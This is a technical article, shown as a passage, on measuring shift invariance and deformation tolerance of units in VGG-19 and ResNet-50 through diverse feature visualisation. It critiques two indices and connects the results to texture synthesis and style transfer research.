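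The smallest distance avoids the problem because a single pair of identical images reduces it to zero. At each step, the term pushes the two closest images apart. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) kept the smallest distance for this reason in a later version of the method for nerve cells in mice, described in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*.

### Why distance in the preceding layer

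The distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their activations in the preceding convolutional layer:

$$d(x_i,x_j) = \|\mathbf{y}^{(l-1)}_i - \mathbf{y}^{(l-1)}_j\|_2 .$$

For a unit in conv3_1, the preceding layer is conv2_2. A patch of 24 by 24 pixels gives 6 by 6 outputs in each of its 128 channels, so the comparison is between two lists of 4,608 numbers.

Cadena and colleagues chose the conv2_2 feature space to encourage differences that matter perceptually. Faint noise across a whole patch can add as much to the pixel distance between two images as a moved edge, but it adds little to their distance in conv2_2 if the filters up to that layer barely respond to it.

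The choice also affects which invariances the search can find. If every channel of conv2_2 were invariant to the phase of some stripes, the conv3_1 unit would be too, but sliding the stripes would leave the distance at zero. The diversity term therefore favours invariance that arises between the two layers over invariance inherited from earlier layers. Distances from different layers are also hard to compare, because there is a max-pooling layer between conv2_2 and conv3_1 but not between conv3_1 and conv3_2.

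The lists also keep the outputs at different positions separate, whereas the diversity term in *Feature Visualization* combines them. Olah and colleagues multiplied the outputs of each pair of channels at each position, summed the products over all positions, and compared images by these sums. Moving a texture sideways hardly changes the sums, so their term barely rewards the variation that a shift-invariant unit allows.

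### Why a single unit

Cadena and colleagues made each image exactly as large as the unit's receptive field, so that the channel produced only one output. With a larger image, the channel would have produced outputs at many positions, and their sum hardly depends on where a pattern lies. Even a channel of simple cells would then appear phase invariant, because shifting a grating by one pixel only moves the outputs to neighboring cells.

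### Setting the weight on variety

A small λ gives six nearly identical images, and a large one gives varied images that no longer excite the unit. Cadena and colleagues ran the search with eleven values of λ, doubling from 0.02 to 20.48. For each unit they kept the largest value at which the batch's average activation stayed above 90% of the maximum, and they used the six images from that run as the unit's templates.

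They first tried the method on a model with known invariance, Hubel and Wiesel's complex cell with a slight preference for one phase. With λ at zero, four of the six images ended at the preferred phase. With λ at 2, the phases of the six images were evenly spaced around the full cycle. With λ at 10, some images excited the cell poorly. For a model simple cell, no comparable range of λ made the images more varied with little loss of activation.

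The threshold in this test was 80%, because the model's response stays above that level at every phase. There is no such guide for a trained network, so Cadena and colleagues chose 90% by inspecting the results for conv3_1.

Two units in conv3_2 behaved much like the model complex cell. At λ = 2.56, their images were clearly more varied than those from six ordinary restarts, and the activation was still high. At λ = 10, the activation dropped and the images deteriorated. For most units in the layers studied, the images could become considerably more varied before the activation fell by a tenth.

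### A network with random weights

Some of this variety might come from the architecture alone. Max-pooling discards the exact position of the largest value regardless of the filters, and any unit that responds to an image will respond almost as well to slightly altered versions. To check, Cadena and colleagues repeated the search in a network with the same layers as VGG-19 but random weights. Because activations and distances have different scales in the two networks, the researchers divided each measure by its value at λ = 0.

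All 256 units of the trained conv3_1 were more invariant than the units with random weights. In the trained layer, the search raised the smallest distance at least twofold, and up to a hundredfold according to the paper's text, while keeping 90% of the activation. The hundredfold figure needs some caution because the axis of Cadena and colleagues' histogram of these gains ends at 25. The trained units were also more invariant in the other layers from conv1_2 to conv3_4, where the comparison used a sample of random units.

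Both networks have the same pooling layers, so pooling alone cannot explain the difference, and training must have produced filters that make the units more tolerant. But the size of the gain does not directly measure invariance, because it also depends on the starting value. When restarts at λ = 0 all reach nearly the same image, the smallest distance is close to zero, and even a modest spread is a large multiple of it. If a random unit has several separate peaks, its restarts may already differ at λ = 0, which leaves less room for a relative gain. Part of the gap between the networks could therefore reflect how closely the restarts agreed at λ = 0.

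### A grid and a ring

The templates also show what kind of variation a unit accepts. Cadena and colleagues describe two units in conv3_1 in detail.

The unit in channel 13 responds to a dark grid on a brighter background. The grid lines vary in position and direction across the six templates, but their spacing and colour stay much the same. The background can have any colour. This is a texture unit, which requires a certain repeating pattern but responds to it anywhere in the receptive field.

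The unit in channel 22 responds to a circular feature in the lower half of its receptive field. The feature stays in the same place in all six templates, but its size and colours vary. Across the contour, the brightness rises and falls like a sine wave whose phase differs between templates. A small phase shift moves the contour inwards or outwards, changing the size of the circle, and a shift of half a cycle swaps light and dark.

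A change in the circle's size is a deformation. If the radius grows from 6 to 7 pixels, the left side moves one pixel left and the right side one pixel right, so the displacement field has a gradient of about 0.14. The unit therefore tolerates parts of its pattern moving in opposite directions, but it responds poorly if the whole circle moves elsewhere. Cadena and colleagues call such a unit a shape detector. Like the hand-built corner detector, it has phase-tolerant parts at fixed places, but its parts lie along a curve.

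Cadena and colleagues found similar units in several layers and regard these two as the ends of a continuous range. They assigned the labels by eye. A unit that tolerates a shift of a few pixels is harder to judge this way than one whose grid moves about, and six images cannot show everything that excites a unit. The study went on to define numerical indices, starting from the contrast between these two units.

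### How the settings could shape the templates

The threshold matters because even a unit with no special invariance can give 90% of its maximal response to somewhat varied images. The simple cell with 8-pixel stripes keeps 90% of its response when the stripes slide by 0.57 pixels either way, and 80% when they slide by 0.82. Images can differ more in content that the filter ignores. If a unit has one linear filter and every image has the same norm, such content can make up 19% of an image's squared norm and the response will still be 90% of the maximum, since √0.81 = 0.9. Six images that differ only in this ignored content can each be about two thirds of the image norm from every other in pixel space. Six gratings at evenly spaced phases, which would be ideal templates for a complex cell, are at least one norm apart. The gap between a unit with no invariance and one with complete phase invariance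 is therefore narrower than the threshold suggests.

The prior and the distance measure both work against such padding, because meaningless content is improbable in photographs and tends to have little effect on the preceding layer. Some can still remain. Olah and colleagues warn that the pressure to make images differ can introduce unrelated details, and they found eyes in some of their images. The 90% rule applies to the batch average, so a batch with five images at full activation and one at 40% would pass. Ding and colleagues tightened this by requiring each image to reach 85% of the best image's response.

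*Feature Visualization* points out that with a learned prior, it may be unclear which features of an image come from the unit and which from the prior. In this study the prior had the same weight for every unit, so it cannot by itself explain why one unit of conv3_1 prefers a movable grid and another a fixed circle. Comparisons between layers are less safe, because the logarithm of P is a sum over pixels and a patch for conv3_4 has four times as many pixels as one for conv3_1. With α fixed, the prior may therefore have a stronger effect in conv3_4, unless the activations there are also larger.

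The fixed norm has a similar side effect, because a pattern that fills the whole patch must have lower contrast than a compact one of equal norm. If the compact pattern covers a quarter of the area, its contrast is twice as high. Cadena and colleagues halved the average norm because their images tended to be concentrated in the middle of the patch. The difference in contrast could matter when comparing a texture unit, whose pattern fills its receptive field, with a shape unit. In a network without bias terms, halving the contrast would halve every response and leave the ranking unchanged. VGG-19 has bias terms, so lower contrast may reduce the responses to some patterns more than others.

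Ding and colleagues, who include Cadena and Ecker from the 2018 study, changed most of these settings. They replaced the learned prior with a blurred gradient and fixed contrast, measured distance in pixels, and started from the unit's best image with added noise. They then varied their own procedure for 97 nerve cells, using white noise as the starting point, the responses of the whole population as the distance measure, and a different method of generating images. In every variant, the images for a cell resembled its original set more than the images for other cells. This makes it less likely that one arbitrary setting creates the variety. However, the tests used a three-layer network fitted to recordings from mice and measured distances between grey-scale images, so they do not show how far the colours and sizes in the VGG-19 templates depend on the prior.

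## VGG-19: the two indices, their anticorrelation and the fall with depth

Looking at the templates is enough to tell the movable grid of channel 13 from the fixed ring of channel 22, but most units fall somewhere in between. Cadena and colleagues therefore computed two ratios to place every unit on a scale. Each divides a unit's mean response to a new set of images by its mean response to its six templates. A value near 1 means the new images excite the unit about as well as the templates do.

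### The shift index

For the shift index, the new images are crops of one large picture. Cadena and colleagues took an image twice as wide and twice as high as the unit's receptive field. They optimised it to make the average activation over all possible crops of receptive-field size as high as possible. Then

$$\text{shift index} = \frac{\text{mean response to all crops}}{\text{mean response to the templates}}.$$

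For a unit in conv3_1, the picture is 48 pixels wide and each crop is 24 pixels wide. If the crop moves one pixel at a time, it has 25 positions in each direction, or 625 in all.

Before a crop reaches the unit, a soft round window fades its edges. At a distance r from the centre of the crop, the window multiplies the contrast by

$$e^{-(r/\sigma)^4},$$

where the receptive field is about 2.5σ wide. In conv3_1, σ is then about 9.6 pixels. The window keeps 86% of the contrast 6 pixels from the centre, 9% at the middle of each side and almost nothing in the corners. The crops thus resemble the templates, which also tend to be concentrated in the middle of the patch.

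Moving the crop one pixel to the right shifts nearly the same content one pixel to the left, so the average response can be high only if the unit responds to many displaced views of that content. The model complex cell does. Its best picture is a large grating, every crop of which is the same grating at some phase, and its shift index is close to 1. A model simple cell responds to the same crops with the positive half of a cosine, which averages 1/π, or 32% of its peak, over a full cycle. If its templates excite it at 90% of the peak, its shift index is about 0.35.

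For many of the units that Cadena and colleagues had labelled as texture detectors, the crops looked like the templates and produced almost as strong a response. The shape detectors responded substantially less to the crops than to the templates. One unit in conv3_1 prefers a circular pattern at the top right of its receptive field, with rays towards the bottom left. The large picture optimised for this unit was a field of oriented edges without the circular pattern. Cadena and colleagues point out that maximising a whole channel can hide a unit's shape preference in the same way.

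### The linear combination index

Six templates form 15 pairs. For each pair, Cadena and colleagues averaged the two images pixel by pixel, rescaled the result to the norm of the templates and recorded the unit's response. Then

$$\text{linear combination index} = \frac{\text{mean response to the 15 averages}}{\text{mean response to the 6 templates}}.$$

The idea comes from the corner detector, where mixing two templates gives another corner with slightly shifted edges. Cadena and colleagues call it counterintuitive that such mixtures should also excite a unit in a trained network, because several nonlinear layers separate the unit from the pixels. They expected this to happen if the unit's pattern is made of parts that each behave like a complex cell.

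The same should hold for the ring of channel 22. Averaging two templates with nearby phases gives a ring of intermediate size, which the unit also responds to.

Averaging two templates of a texture unit usually superimposes two patterns that do not line up. Suppose one template shows a grid with lines 8 pixels apart, and a second shows the same grid moved 4 pixels sideways. In their average, the vertical lines are 4 pixels apart and have half the contrast. The unit in channel 13 responds only to grids of roughly the right scale, so it would probably respond less to the average. Cadena and colleagues found that averaging spoiled the patterns of texture units and substantially reduced the response.

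### What the scatter plots show

A few striking examples may not be representative, so Cadena and colleagues plotted one index against the other for all 1,280 units (one per channel) in six layers, from conv2_1 to conv3_4. They also showed templates for conv1_2 but did not plot its indices. They report that shift invariance and tolerance to local deformation appear to be anticorrelated over a wide range of layers, most clearly in conv3.

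They give no correlation coefficient, so the strength of the relation is unknown. The negative correlation in conv3 is unlikely to be due to chance. With 256 units in the layer, even a correlation of −0.13 would differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and a trend that weak would hardly be visible in a scatter plot. The shared denominator does not explain the negative correlation either, because dividing two unrelated quantities by the same noisy number tends to produce a positive one.

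In the histograms for conv3_1, the axis starts at 0.2 for the shift index and at 0.5 for the linear combination index, which suggests that the indices have different ranges. Cropping can apparently remove most of a unit's response, while mixing templates leaves at least about half of it, even in texture units.

Cadena and colleagues also observed that higher layers tend to be less shift invariant than lower ones, citing the layers within conv3 as an example. This comparison is cleaner than one between groups because all four conv3 layers have 256 channels and the same grid spacing, with no pooling between them. They don't report layer averages, so the size of the fall, like the strength of the anticorrelation, is uncertain.

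The six layers are the third to the eighth of the network's sixteen convolutional layers. Receptive fields are 48 pixels wide in conv3_4 and 252 pixels wide in the last layer, where units respond to much larger parts of objects. The trend may continue, level off or reverse in conv4 and conv5. In a different test on AlexNet, an older network, shift invariance rose with depth.

### Why a trained unit might have only one of the properties

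Cadena and colleagues explain the shape end of the range by noting that a shape unit responds to certain structures at certain places in its receptive field, so no texture can activate it strongly at every offset. Each structure can still vary in phase, which gives the unit its local tolerance. Cadena and colleagues report the fall with depth but do not explain it. The explanations in the next three paragraphs are inferred from the architecture and have not been tested directly in VGG-19.

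A pattern that nearly fills the receptive field has little room to move. In a receptive field of 24 pixels, a centred ring 12 pixels across can move 6 pixels either way before part of it leaves, while a ring 20 pixels across can move only 2. Slightly changing the ring's outline takes much less room than moving it. The limit on movement does not apply to a repeating texture.

The number of parts also matters. Suppose a texture puts a suitable edge under any given part of a unit at half of all offsets, independently of the other parts. A unit with two parts then has edges under both at a quarter of the offsets, and a unit with four parts has edges under all of them at only a sixteenth. Small separate movements of the parts don't compound in this way if the unit's output is the geometric mean of its parts' responses. If each part keeps 88% of its response, the unit keeps 88% of its output, however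 many parts it has. Real units won't fit these assumptions exactly, but adding parts could lower shift invariance while leaving local tolerance almost unchanged. Each layer in conv3 reads 3 by 3 positions of the layer below, across all its channels, so units in later layers can combine more parts in fixed arrangements. That would produce both the anticorrelation and the fall with depth.

The lack of pooling within conv3 may contribute to the fall. The receptive field doubles in width from conv3_1 to conv3_4, with no pooling layer in between to make the responses less dependent on position. The learned filters could still do some pooling.

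Cells in the visual cortex show a similar trade-off. *How Invariant Feature Selectivity Is Achieved in Cortex* (Sharpee, 2016) discusses models fitted to the responses of cells in V4, a middle stage of visual processing, while animals watched natural films. Each cell's model compares the image with the same two features at every position, combines the two results, and takes the largest value over a range of positions. The features and the width of that range are estimated from the cell's responses, typically to about 30,000 film frames. Cells that preferred tightly curved contours had smaller ranges of position invariance than cells that preferred straighter ones. This was surprising because complexity and invariance both increase from one stage of the visual system to the next. Later experiments with artificial curved stimuli found the same relation.

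The two features of a V4 cell often formed a quadrature pair across a curved contour, much like the ring in channel 22. Sharpee explains why such a pair gives tolerance to small movements. An odd filter is approximately the difference between two slightly displaced copies of an even one, and for plain stripes this is exact apart from a scale factor:

$$\cos\omega(u-\delta)-\cos\omega(u+\delta)=2\sin(\omega\delta)\,\sin(\omega u).$$

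A cell with both filters can therefore respond to its contour at neighbouring positions. In V4, this local tolerance was in addition to the wider position invariance that the model captured with its explicit range.

Sharpee suggests that a V4 cell sums signals from complex cells across orientations, which produces a preference for curves, and then across positions, which produces position invariance. In any one cell, one of these two sums seems to dominate. A similar trade-off may apply to units in VGG-19, since each has a limited number of weights (2,304 per filter in conv3_2, for instance). A unit becomes less sensitive to a feature's position if its filter gives that feature similar weights at neighbouring positions, but it prefers a particular arrangement if the filter gives weight to different features at different positions. The V4 results make this explanation more plausible, but they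 come from a different system and use a different measure of invariance.

### An average is not a deformation

All of this assumes that the linear combination index measures tolerance to local deformation. The assumption can be checked on the model cells, because formulas give their responses to shifts, stretches and mixtures.

If the search found six templates for the energy model of a complex cell, with phases spaced 60 degrees apart, the rescaled average would produce the full response in 12 of the 15 pairs. The gratings in the other three pairs have opposite phases and cancel. If these pairs count as zero, the linear combination index is 12/15, or 0.8. Templates from a real search would rarely have exactly opposite phases, so some of the grating would remain, and rescaling would magnify it along with any unrelated detail. The index would probably lie between 0.8 and 1, so Cadena and colleagues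 are right that a complex cell would score high on both measures.

The next unit outputs the smaller of two complex cells' energies. One cell responds to stripes 8 pixels apart and the other to stripes 4 pixels apart, so the unit's preferred image is the sum of both gratings. Neither energy depends on phase, so the unit is as shift invariant as a single complex cell. It also tolerates small warps. If both envelopes have a standard deviation of 4 pixels, a 5% stretch leaves 98% of one energy and 91% of the other, so the unit keeps 91% of its response.

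Averaging the unit's preferred image with a copy shifted by 4 pixels cancels the wide stripes, because the shift is half their period. It is a full period for the narrow stripes, so they are unchanged. One of the two energies is now zero, and so is the output, although the original and the shifted copy each excite the unit fully.

The index for this unit depends on which templates the search finds. Suppose it finds six copies of the preferred image, each shifted by another sixth of the longer period. When the templates are averaged in pairs, three pairs produce no response. Six produce half the response, because averaging weakens the narrow stripes more than the wide ones. The other six produce the full response, because both gratings lose the same amount of contrast and rescaling restores it. The linear combination index is therefore 0.6, lower than for the single complex cell, even though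 the unit is not especially sensitive to small movements of parts of its pattern.

The error is the opposite for a simple cell. A unit with no tolerance would have six identical templates. Their averages would equal the templates, so the index would be exactly 1. If the templates share 90% of their norm with the filter and differ only in content that the filter doesn't respond to, averaging cancels some of this content, and rescaling then strengthens the part that the filter detects. For six templates that are as far apart as this allows, the index is about 1.06.

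The table compares the three model units. The stretch is centred on a point 20 pixels from the centre of the filters, so it also moves the stripes at the filters' centre by 1 pixel. The shift indices are calculated assuming that the crops and the templates have the same contrast under the filters.

| Model unit | Response after a 4-pixel shift | Response after a 5% stretch | Shift index | Linear combination index |
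|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cell | 0% | 70% | 0.35 | 1.06 |
| Complex cell | 100% | 98% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Smaller of two energies | 100% | 91% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The two indices are anticorrelated in these three units, but both shift-invariant units tolerate the stretch better than the simple cell. A scatter plot of the indices would therefore give the wrong impression of how shift invariance and tolerance to deformation are related.

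The error arises because the index combines how different the templates are with whether the unit responds to their mixtures. A shift-invariant unit gets templates in widely different positions, so averaging them superimposes misaligned patterns. The unit therefore scores low because it is shift-invariant, whether or not it would tolerate slightly bent lines. The effect should be larger for richer textures, because they have more components that can cancel. Nobody has shown that the grid unit of channel 13 responds poorly to a slightly warped grid. It may well respond strongly, since the position and direction of its lines can vary.

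Low variety among templates cannot explain every high score in the trained network. In conv3_1, the search at least doubled the smallest distance between templates for every unit, and the rings of channel 22 differ visibly in size. A high linear combination index is reasonable evidence of local tolerance in such units when their templates are varied, but it is weak evidence on its own because a network with less varied templates tends to get higher values.

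The anticorrelation in VGG-19 is therefore best read as a relation between shift invariance and the response to mixtures. Part of it probably reflects a real difference between units with fixed arrangements and units that accept a pattern anywhere. Another part may come from the measure, and the two can't be separated using the published plots.

### Where the shift index can mislead

The shift index depends on an optimisation that may fail. In conv3_1, a pixel in the middle of the large picture belongs to 576 of the 625 crops, so a change that improves one crop can worsen hundreds of others. If the search stops at a mediocre picture, the unit gets a low score even when a better texture exists. Cadena and colleagues describe no independent check, such as running the search several times and keeping the best result. The difficulty may also grow with depth, since the search for a unit in conv3_4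 must handle 2,401 crops, by the same count.

The test also uses larger shifts in higher layers, with offsets of up to 10 pixels in conv2_1, 24 in conv3_1 and 48 in conv3_4. If a unit responds to a non-repeating pattern over a range of 8 pixels, that range is 80% of the receptive field's width in conv2_1, a third in conv3_1 and a sixth in conv3_4. The index could therefore fall from layer to layer even if the range in pixels stayed the same. Units that prefer a repeating pattern avoid this problem, because offsets beyond a full period add nothing new. Part of the fall within conv3 may thus come from units that respond over a limited range of positions, and a plot of response against shift in pixels would show how much.

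The index can also be too high. The hand-built corner detector loses 86% of its response when its corner moves by 8 pixels, but a plaid of horizontal and vertical stripes puts a horizontal edge under one of its complex cells and a vertical edge under the other at every offset. If the plaid has enough contrast, every crop excites the detector fully and the index is 1. This is possible because the search is for any texture whose crops all excite the unit, whether or not it contains the unit's preferred pattern. Trained shape units evidently require more than the presence of the right edges, since crops from a field of oriented edges excited them much less than their templates did.

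Contrast also complicates this case. Cadena and colleagues state that they rescaled the averages of template pairs to the templates' norm, but they mention no such step for the crops. If a pattern has even contrast throughout, the soft window reduces its norm to about 56% of the original. At a fixed norm, a plaid that fills the crop is also fainter than a compact corner. Both effects can change the shift index independently of position, and by different amounts in different units.

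A single index for the whole receptive field can obscure differences between its parts. Ding and colleagues extended the crop method to mouse visual cortex and found many cells that accept a shifted texture in one part of the field but require a fixed pattern in another. A shift index for the whole field would suggest that these cells have only moderate or low invariance.

Both indices also define invariance by the size of the response. Ding and colleagues, who define it the same way, note that this may be unsuitable for higher visual areas. Cells in the primate inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of object recognition, often respond less when an object moves or changes size but keep the same order of preference among objects. If a unit in a deep layer responded half as strongly to every pattern after a shift, the shift index would show a large loss. Later layers could still use the unit's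 responses to tell the patterns apart, provided they could compare those responses with the responses of other units.

### Replications and more direct tests

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of both indices on VGG-19 units. Cadena and colleagues also applied both indices to ResNet-50 and found fewer shift-invariant units than in VGG-19. Ding and colleagues kept the crop method and replaced the single score with one that allows part of the receptive field to be fixed. They used no counterpart to the linear combination index, so their work does not test the anticorrelation.

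Tausani and colleagues, who cite the 2018 method, searched for varied images with an evolutionary algorithm that adjusts the input to an image generator. They applied it mainly to the output units of ResNet-50, which each represent an object class, and also to ResNet-18 and a version of VGG16.

The kind of change the output units tolerated depended on where Tausani and colleagues measured the difference between images. When they measured it in pixels, the units tolerated mainly changes in brightness and contrast. When they measured it in a middle layer, the changes were in texture and colour, and in a late layer they included a new viewpoint or several copies of an object. This is a reason for caution about the VGG-19 templates, because Cadena and colleagues measured distance in the layer preceding each one they studied, so the measure differed from layer to layer. Tausani and colleagues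 did not score shifts and local deformations separately in the newer study, so their results cannot settle how the two are related.

*Shape or Texture* (2021) estimates how many units encode shape and how many encode texture by correlating each unit's responses across pairs of images that share either a shape or a texture. In BagNets, networks with deliberately small receptive fields, more units encoded texture than shape. These counts cannot replace either index, because a unit that encodes shape in this sense may respond to an outline anywhere in its receptive field, while the shape units of VGG-19 need their features at particular places.

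Warping the images would test deformation tolerance more directly. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) applies smooth warps of controlled size to images and measures the effect on a network, to find out whether networks learn stability in training or have it from the start. Its measurements therefore describe whole networks, not single units.

The same idea would work for one unit. An experimenter could warp each template with many smooth displacement fields whose average displacement is zero, then divide the mean response by the response to the unwarped template. With displacements of at most 2 pixels, this would test tolerance to small unequal movements without shifting the whole pattern. Shifting the same template by 2, 4, 8 and more pixels would give a matching curve for shift invariance. Neither measurement would require averaging templates or finding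 a texture, and results in pixels would be easier to compare across layers.

Moving through a continuous set of preferred images could also show whether the whole pattern shifts or its parts move relative to each other, which six separate templates can only suggest. In one variant they tried, Ding and colleagues trained a small network to generate such a set from one or two coordinates. Nearby coordinates give similar images and distant ones give different images, but all the images must excite the cell. They did not measure shifts and deformations along the coordinates.

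## ResNet-50: the same method finds few shift-invariant units

Cadena and colleagues applied the same search and the same two indices to ResNet-50 to test whether the mixture of texture units and shape units is specific to VGG-19. ResNet-50 also classifies ImageNet photographs, with similar accuracy.

In VGG-19, a layer passes on only what it has computed from the layer below. ResNet-50, which Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2016, groups its convolutions into blocks of three, and each block adds its result to its own input:

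$$F^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(R(F^{(l-1)}) + F^{(l-1)}\big).$$

Here F^(l−1) is the block's input, R is what the three convolutions compute from it, and ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. The path that carries the input around the convolutions is called a residual connection, or skip connection. In ResNet-50, a name such as conv3_1 refers to a whole block. This block ends with the network's thirteenth convolution, whereas conv3_1 in VGG-19 is the fifth convolution.

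### Poor textures, good averages

The comparison covered the blocks conv2_1, conv2_2, conv2_3 and conv3_1. Their receptive fields are about 19, 27, 35 and 51 pixels wide (43 for conv3_1 in some versions of the network). The VGG-19 layers with published indices have receptive fields 10 to 48 pixels wide.

Under the same 90% rule, the search found templates that were, on average, less varied than in VGG-19. Cadena and colleagues then optimised a large texture for each unit, as before, and found basically no units whose texture crops resembled their templates. The shift indices were also lower than in VGG-19. But averages of template pairs looked much like the templates and still excited the units strongly, which Cadena and colleagues took as a sign of widespread tolerance to local changes.

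Less varied templates tend to raise the linear combination index, which weakens that last conclusion. If two templates of equal norm have a correlation of 0.9, their rescaled average has a correlation of about 0.97 with each of them, and almost any unit would respond to it. If the templates have a correlation of only 0.2, the average's correlation with each falls to about 0.77, so a strong response to it is more informative.

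The shift indices could also be low because the search for a large texture works less well in ResNet-50. Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, reports a remark by Chris Olah that activation maximisation works well in VGG networks without the usual constraints on the image. However, the search for templates in ResNet-50 showed much the same trade-off between variety and activation as in VGG-19, so gradient ascent works there for single patches. Any failure would have to be specific to the harder task of making hundreds of crops activate a unit at once.

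If the low indices are real, the number of shift-invariant units depends on the architecture and not only on the training task, since both networks learned to sort the same photographs into the same classes. This comparison doesn't show which part of the architecture matters, because ResNet-50 has a larger first filter, more layers and a different arrangement of pooling, among other differences.

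Residual connections allow shift invariance. If the direct path carries the response of a simple cell and R adds the responses of simple cells at the other three phases, the block's output is the sum of four simple cells from the hand-built examples, which is nearly phase invariant. But training evidently produces few such units in the early blocks of ResNet-50.

ResNet-50 has fewer shift-invariant units than VGG-19 and responds better to averages, which matches the direction of the anticorrelation within VGG-19. Cadena and colleagues do not report whether the two indices are also anticorrelated within ResNet-50.

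### The conjecture about textures and style

Cadena and colleagues suggested that their result could explain a puzzle from computer graphics. Texture synthesis produces a new image with the texture of an example. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015), by three of the five researchers behind the 2018 study, does this with VGG-19. The method runs the example through the network and, for each pair of channels i and j, computes the sum over positions k that Olah and colleagues also used in their diversity term:

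$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}.$$

These sums form a Gram matrix for each chosen layer. Gradient descent then changes a noise image until its Gram matrices match those of the example. Style transfer uses the same matrices to give a photograph the look of a painting and adds a second term to preserve the photograph's content. Practitioners had found that VGG features work much better for both tasks than features from residual networks. The conjectured reason is that residual networks lack the shift-invariant units that VGG has.

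Although texture units seem well suited to describing textures, even a layer of simple cells would give a description that hardly depends on where the texture lies, because the Gram matrix sums over all positions.

Shift-invariant units could help in a subtler way. The product of two simple cells' outputs depends on how their preferred stripes line up. With complex cells, it depends mainly on whether both patterns are present, so a Gram matrix of complex cells would allow more variation between the example and the new image. Cadena and colleagues did not test whether this improves the result.

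Wang, Li and Vasconcelos found in *Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* (2021) that VGG-19 transfers style more faithfully than ResNet-50 even when neither network has been trained. In the 2018 control experiment, VGG units with random weights were much less invariant than trained ones, so learned invariance cannot be the main reason for VGG's advantage. For texture synthesis, *Optimal Textures* (2020) cites a 2016 finding that a single layer of random filters can match the full method, and attributes this to a powerful optimiser. Each unit in such a layer has only one linear filter, so it cannot be phase invariant.

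### Residual connections and peaked activations

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by changing one component of the architecture at a time, such as filter size, depth, normalisation or pooling. Removing the residual connections from a random-weight ResNet-50 greatly improved its style transfer. Three further changes brought the results closer to those of VGG-19: 3-by-3 filters instead of 7-by-7 ones, simpler blocks, and max-pooling between groups of layers. Putting residual connections back into this VGG-like network erased all the gains and produced the worst images of the series.

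Their explanation starts from the formula for a block. The block's input has already passed through a ReLU, so it is never negative. A large value stays large unless R adds an equally large negative number, and it grows if R adds a positive one. Wang and colleagues followed activations at random positions through the network and saw peaks grow with depth. When a layer suppressed one peak, larger ones appeared in other channels.

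Peaks matter because style transfer compares Gram matrices by squared differences. Suppose one channel has an activation of 10 and another an activation of 1. Each position then contributes 100 and 1 to their diagonal entries in the Gram matrix. A 10% error in each contribution gives a squared difference of 100 for the first channel and 0.01 for the second, so the optimisation mostly reproduces a few strong patterns.

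Wang and colleagues measured how peaked a layer's activations are by turning them into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each value and divides by the total, and then computing the entropy. For four activations, the normalised entropy is 1, its maximum, when all are equal, and about 0.003 when they are 10, 1, 1 and 1. In networks with random weights, entropy fell towards the deeper layers when there were residual connections and stayed high when there were none.

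To fix this, they applied the same softmax to the activations before computing the losses, leaving the network unchanged. They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of two images looked more like a given style image. The table shows how often the workers chose the second option in each pair.

| Pair of networks | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, or ResNet-50 with softmax | 83.0% | 84.3% |
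| VGG-19, or VGG-19 with softmax | 51.7% | 55.7% |
| VGG-19, or ResNet-50 with softmax | 66.7% | 76.7% |

With softmax, ResNet-50 did better than ordinary VGG-19 and synthesised textures with more diverse patterns than it did without softmax. This is strong evidence against the conjecture, because ResNet-50 had the same filters and units in both conditions. Wang and colleagues also report that multiplying the activations by a constant below 0.1 works, and *Artistic Neural Style Transfer Algorithms with Activation Smoothing* (2024) found that a factor of 0.001 has a similar effect to softmax. A constant factor cancels out of the shift index, so it cannot make a unit more shift invariant.

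The same observation is a problem for the explanation based on peaks. When every activation is multiplied by 0.1, a peak ten times as high as its neighbour stays ten times as high, and the 10% errors in the example above keep their ratio of 10,000 to 1. The entropy rises only because softmax depends on the differences between activations, which shrink. In the optimisation, the overall scale changes. In the loss that Wang and colleagues use, the style term falls by a factor of 10,000 and the content term by a factor of 100, so the balance between them shifts, and the optimiser may also behave differently. Their ablations are good evidence that residual connections cause the trouble, but the remedy may work for reasons other than flatter activations.

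Entropy is not a general measure of how well features match human vision, either. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, a 2022 study, removed the skip connections from ResNets and confirmed that entropy rose at every depth, but the networks became no better at predicting which images people find similar.

### Adversarial training and a comparison of twelve networks

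ResNet-50 can also transfer style with its residual connections in place and no softmax. Nakano used an adversarially trained copy, which had learned to classify images altered slightly to fool it. Its results were much better than an ordinary ResNet-50's and seemed roughly on par with VGG-19's, apart from some noise and artefacts. The two copies of ResNet-50 differed only in their weights. The comparison was informal, since Nakano picked each network's best output by hand after a small search over settings.

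Nakano doubted that this explained the success of VGG, which is only slightly more robust than ResNet as a classifier. In a reply published with the article, Ilyas and colleagues proposed measuring the robustness of individual layers. They measured how far a small change to an image can move a layer's output, relative to the typical distance between outputs for different images. By this measure, the first few layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Single-layer style transfer worked with these early layers and failed with the later, less robust ones.

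Wang and colleagues object that a VGG network with random weights also works, so its robustness would have to come from the architecture rather than the training images. Both accounts could be true if residual connections make the early layers of an ordinary ResNet-50 fragile and adversarial training corrects this. Neither account requires shift-invariant units, although adversarial training might produce some. Applying the shift index to Nakano's two copies of ResNet-50 would show whether it does.

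In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison of twelve networks, including VGG-19 and ResNet-50. They computed Gram matrices from five layers in each network for 5,640 texture images, which people had sorted into 47 classes such as "striped" and "scaly". They then grouped the images by the similarity of their Gram matrices and measured how much information the groups carried about the human classes. Perfect agreement would give about 5.5 bits, and the best layers reached about 2.7.

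In most networks, the information increased with depth. The five VGG-19 layers were the first convolution of each group, and the class structure was clearest in the last three, from conv3_1 onwards. Shift invariance tends to fall with depth in the layers that Cadena and colleagues studied. The two studies overlap only at conv2_1 and conv3_1, but a layer evidently does not need the highest share of shift-invariant units to describe textures well.

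De Paolis and colleagues also compared each network's best layer with its Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks for how well a network predicts human behaviour and activity in the visual cortex. They found no significant correlation, with coefficients between −0.26 and −0.03. With only twelve networks, they could have missed a moderate correlation.

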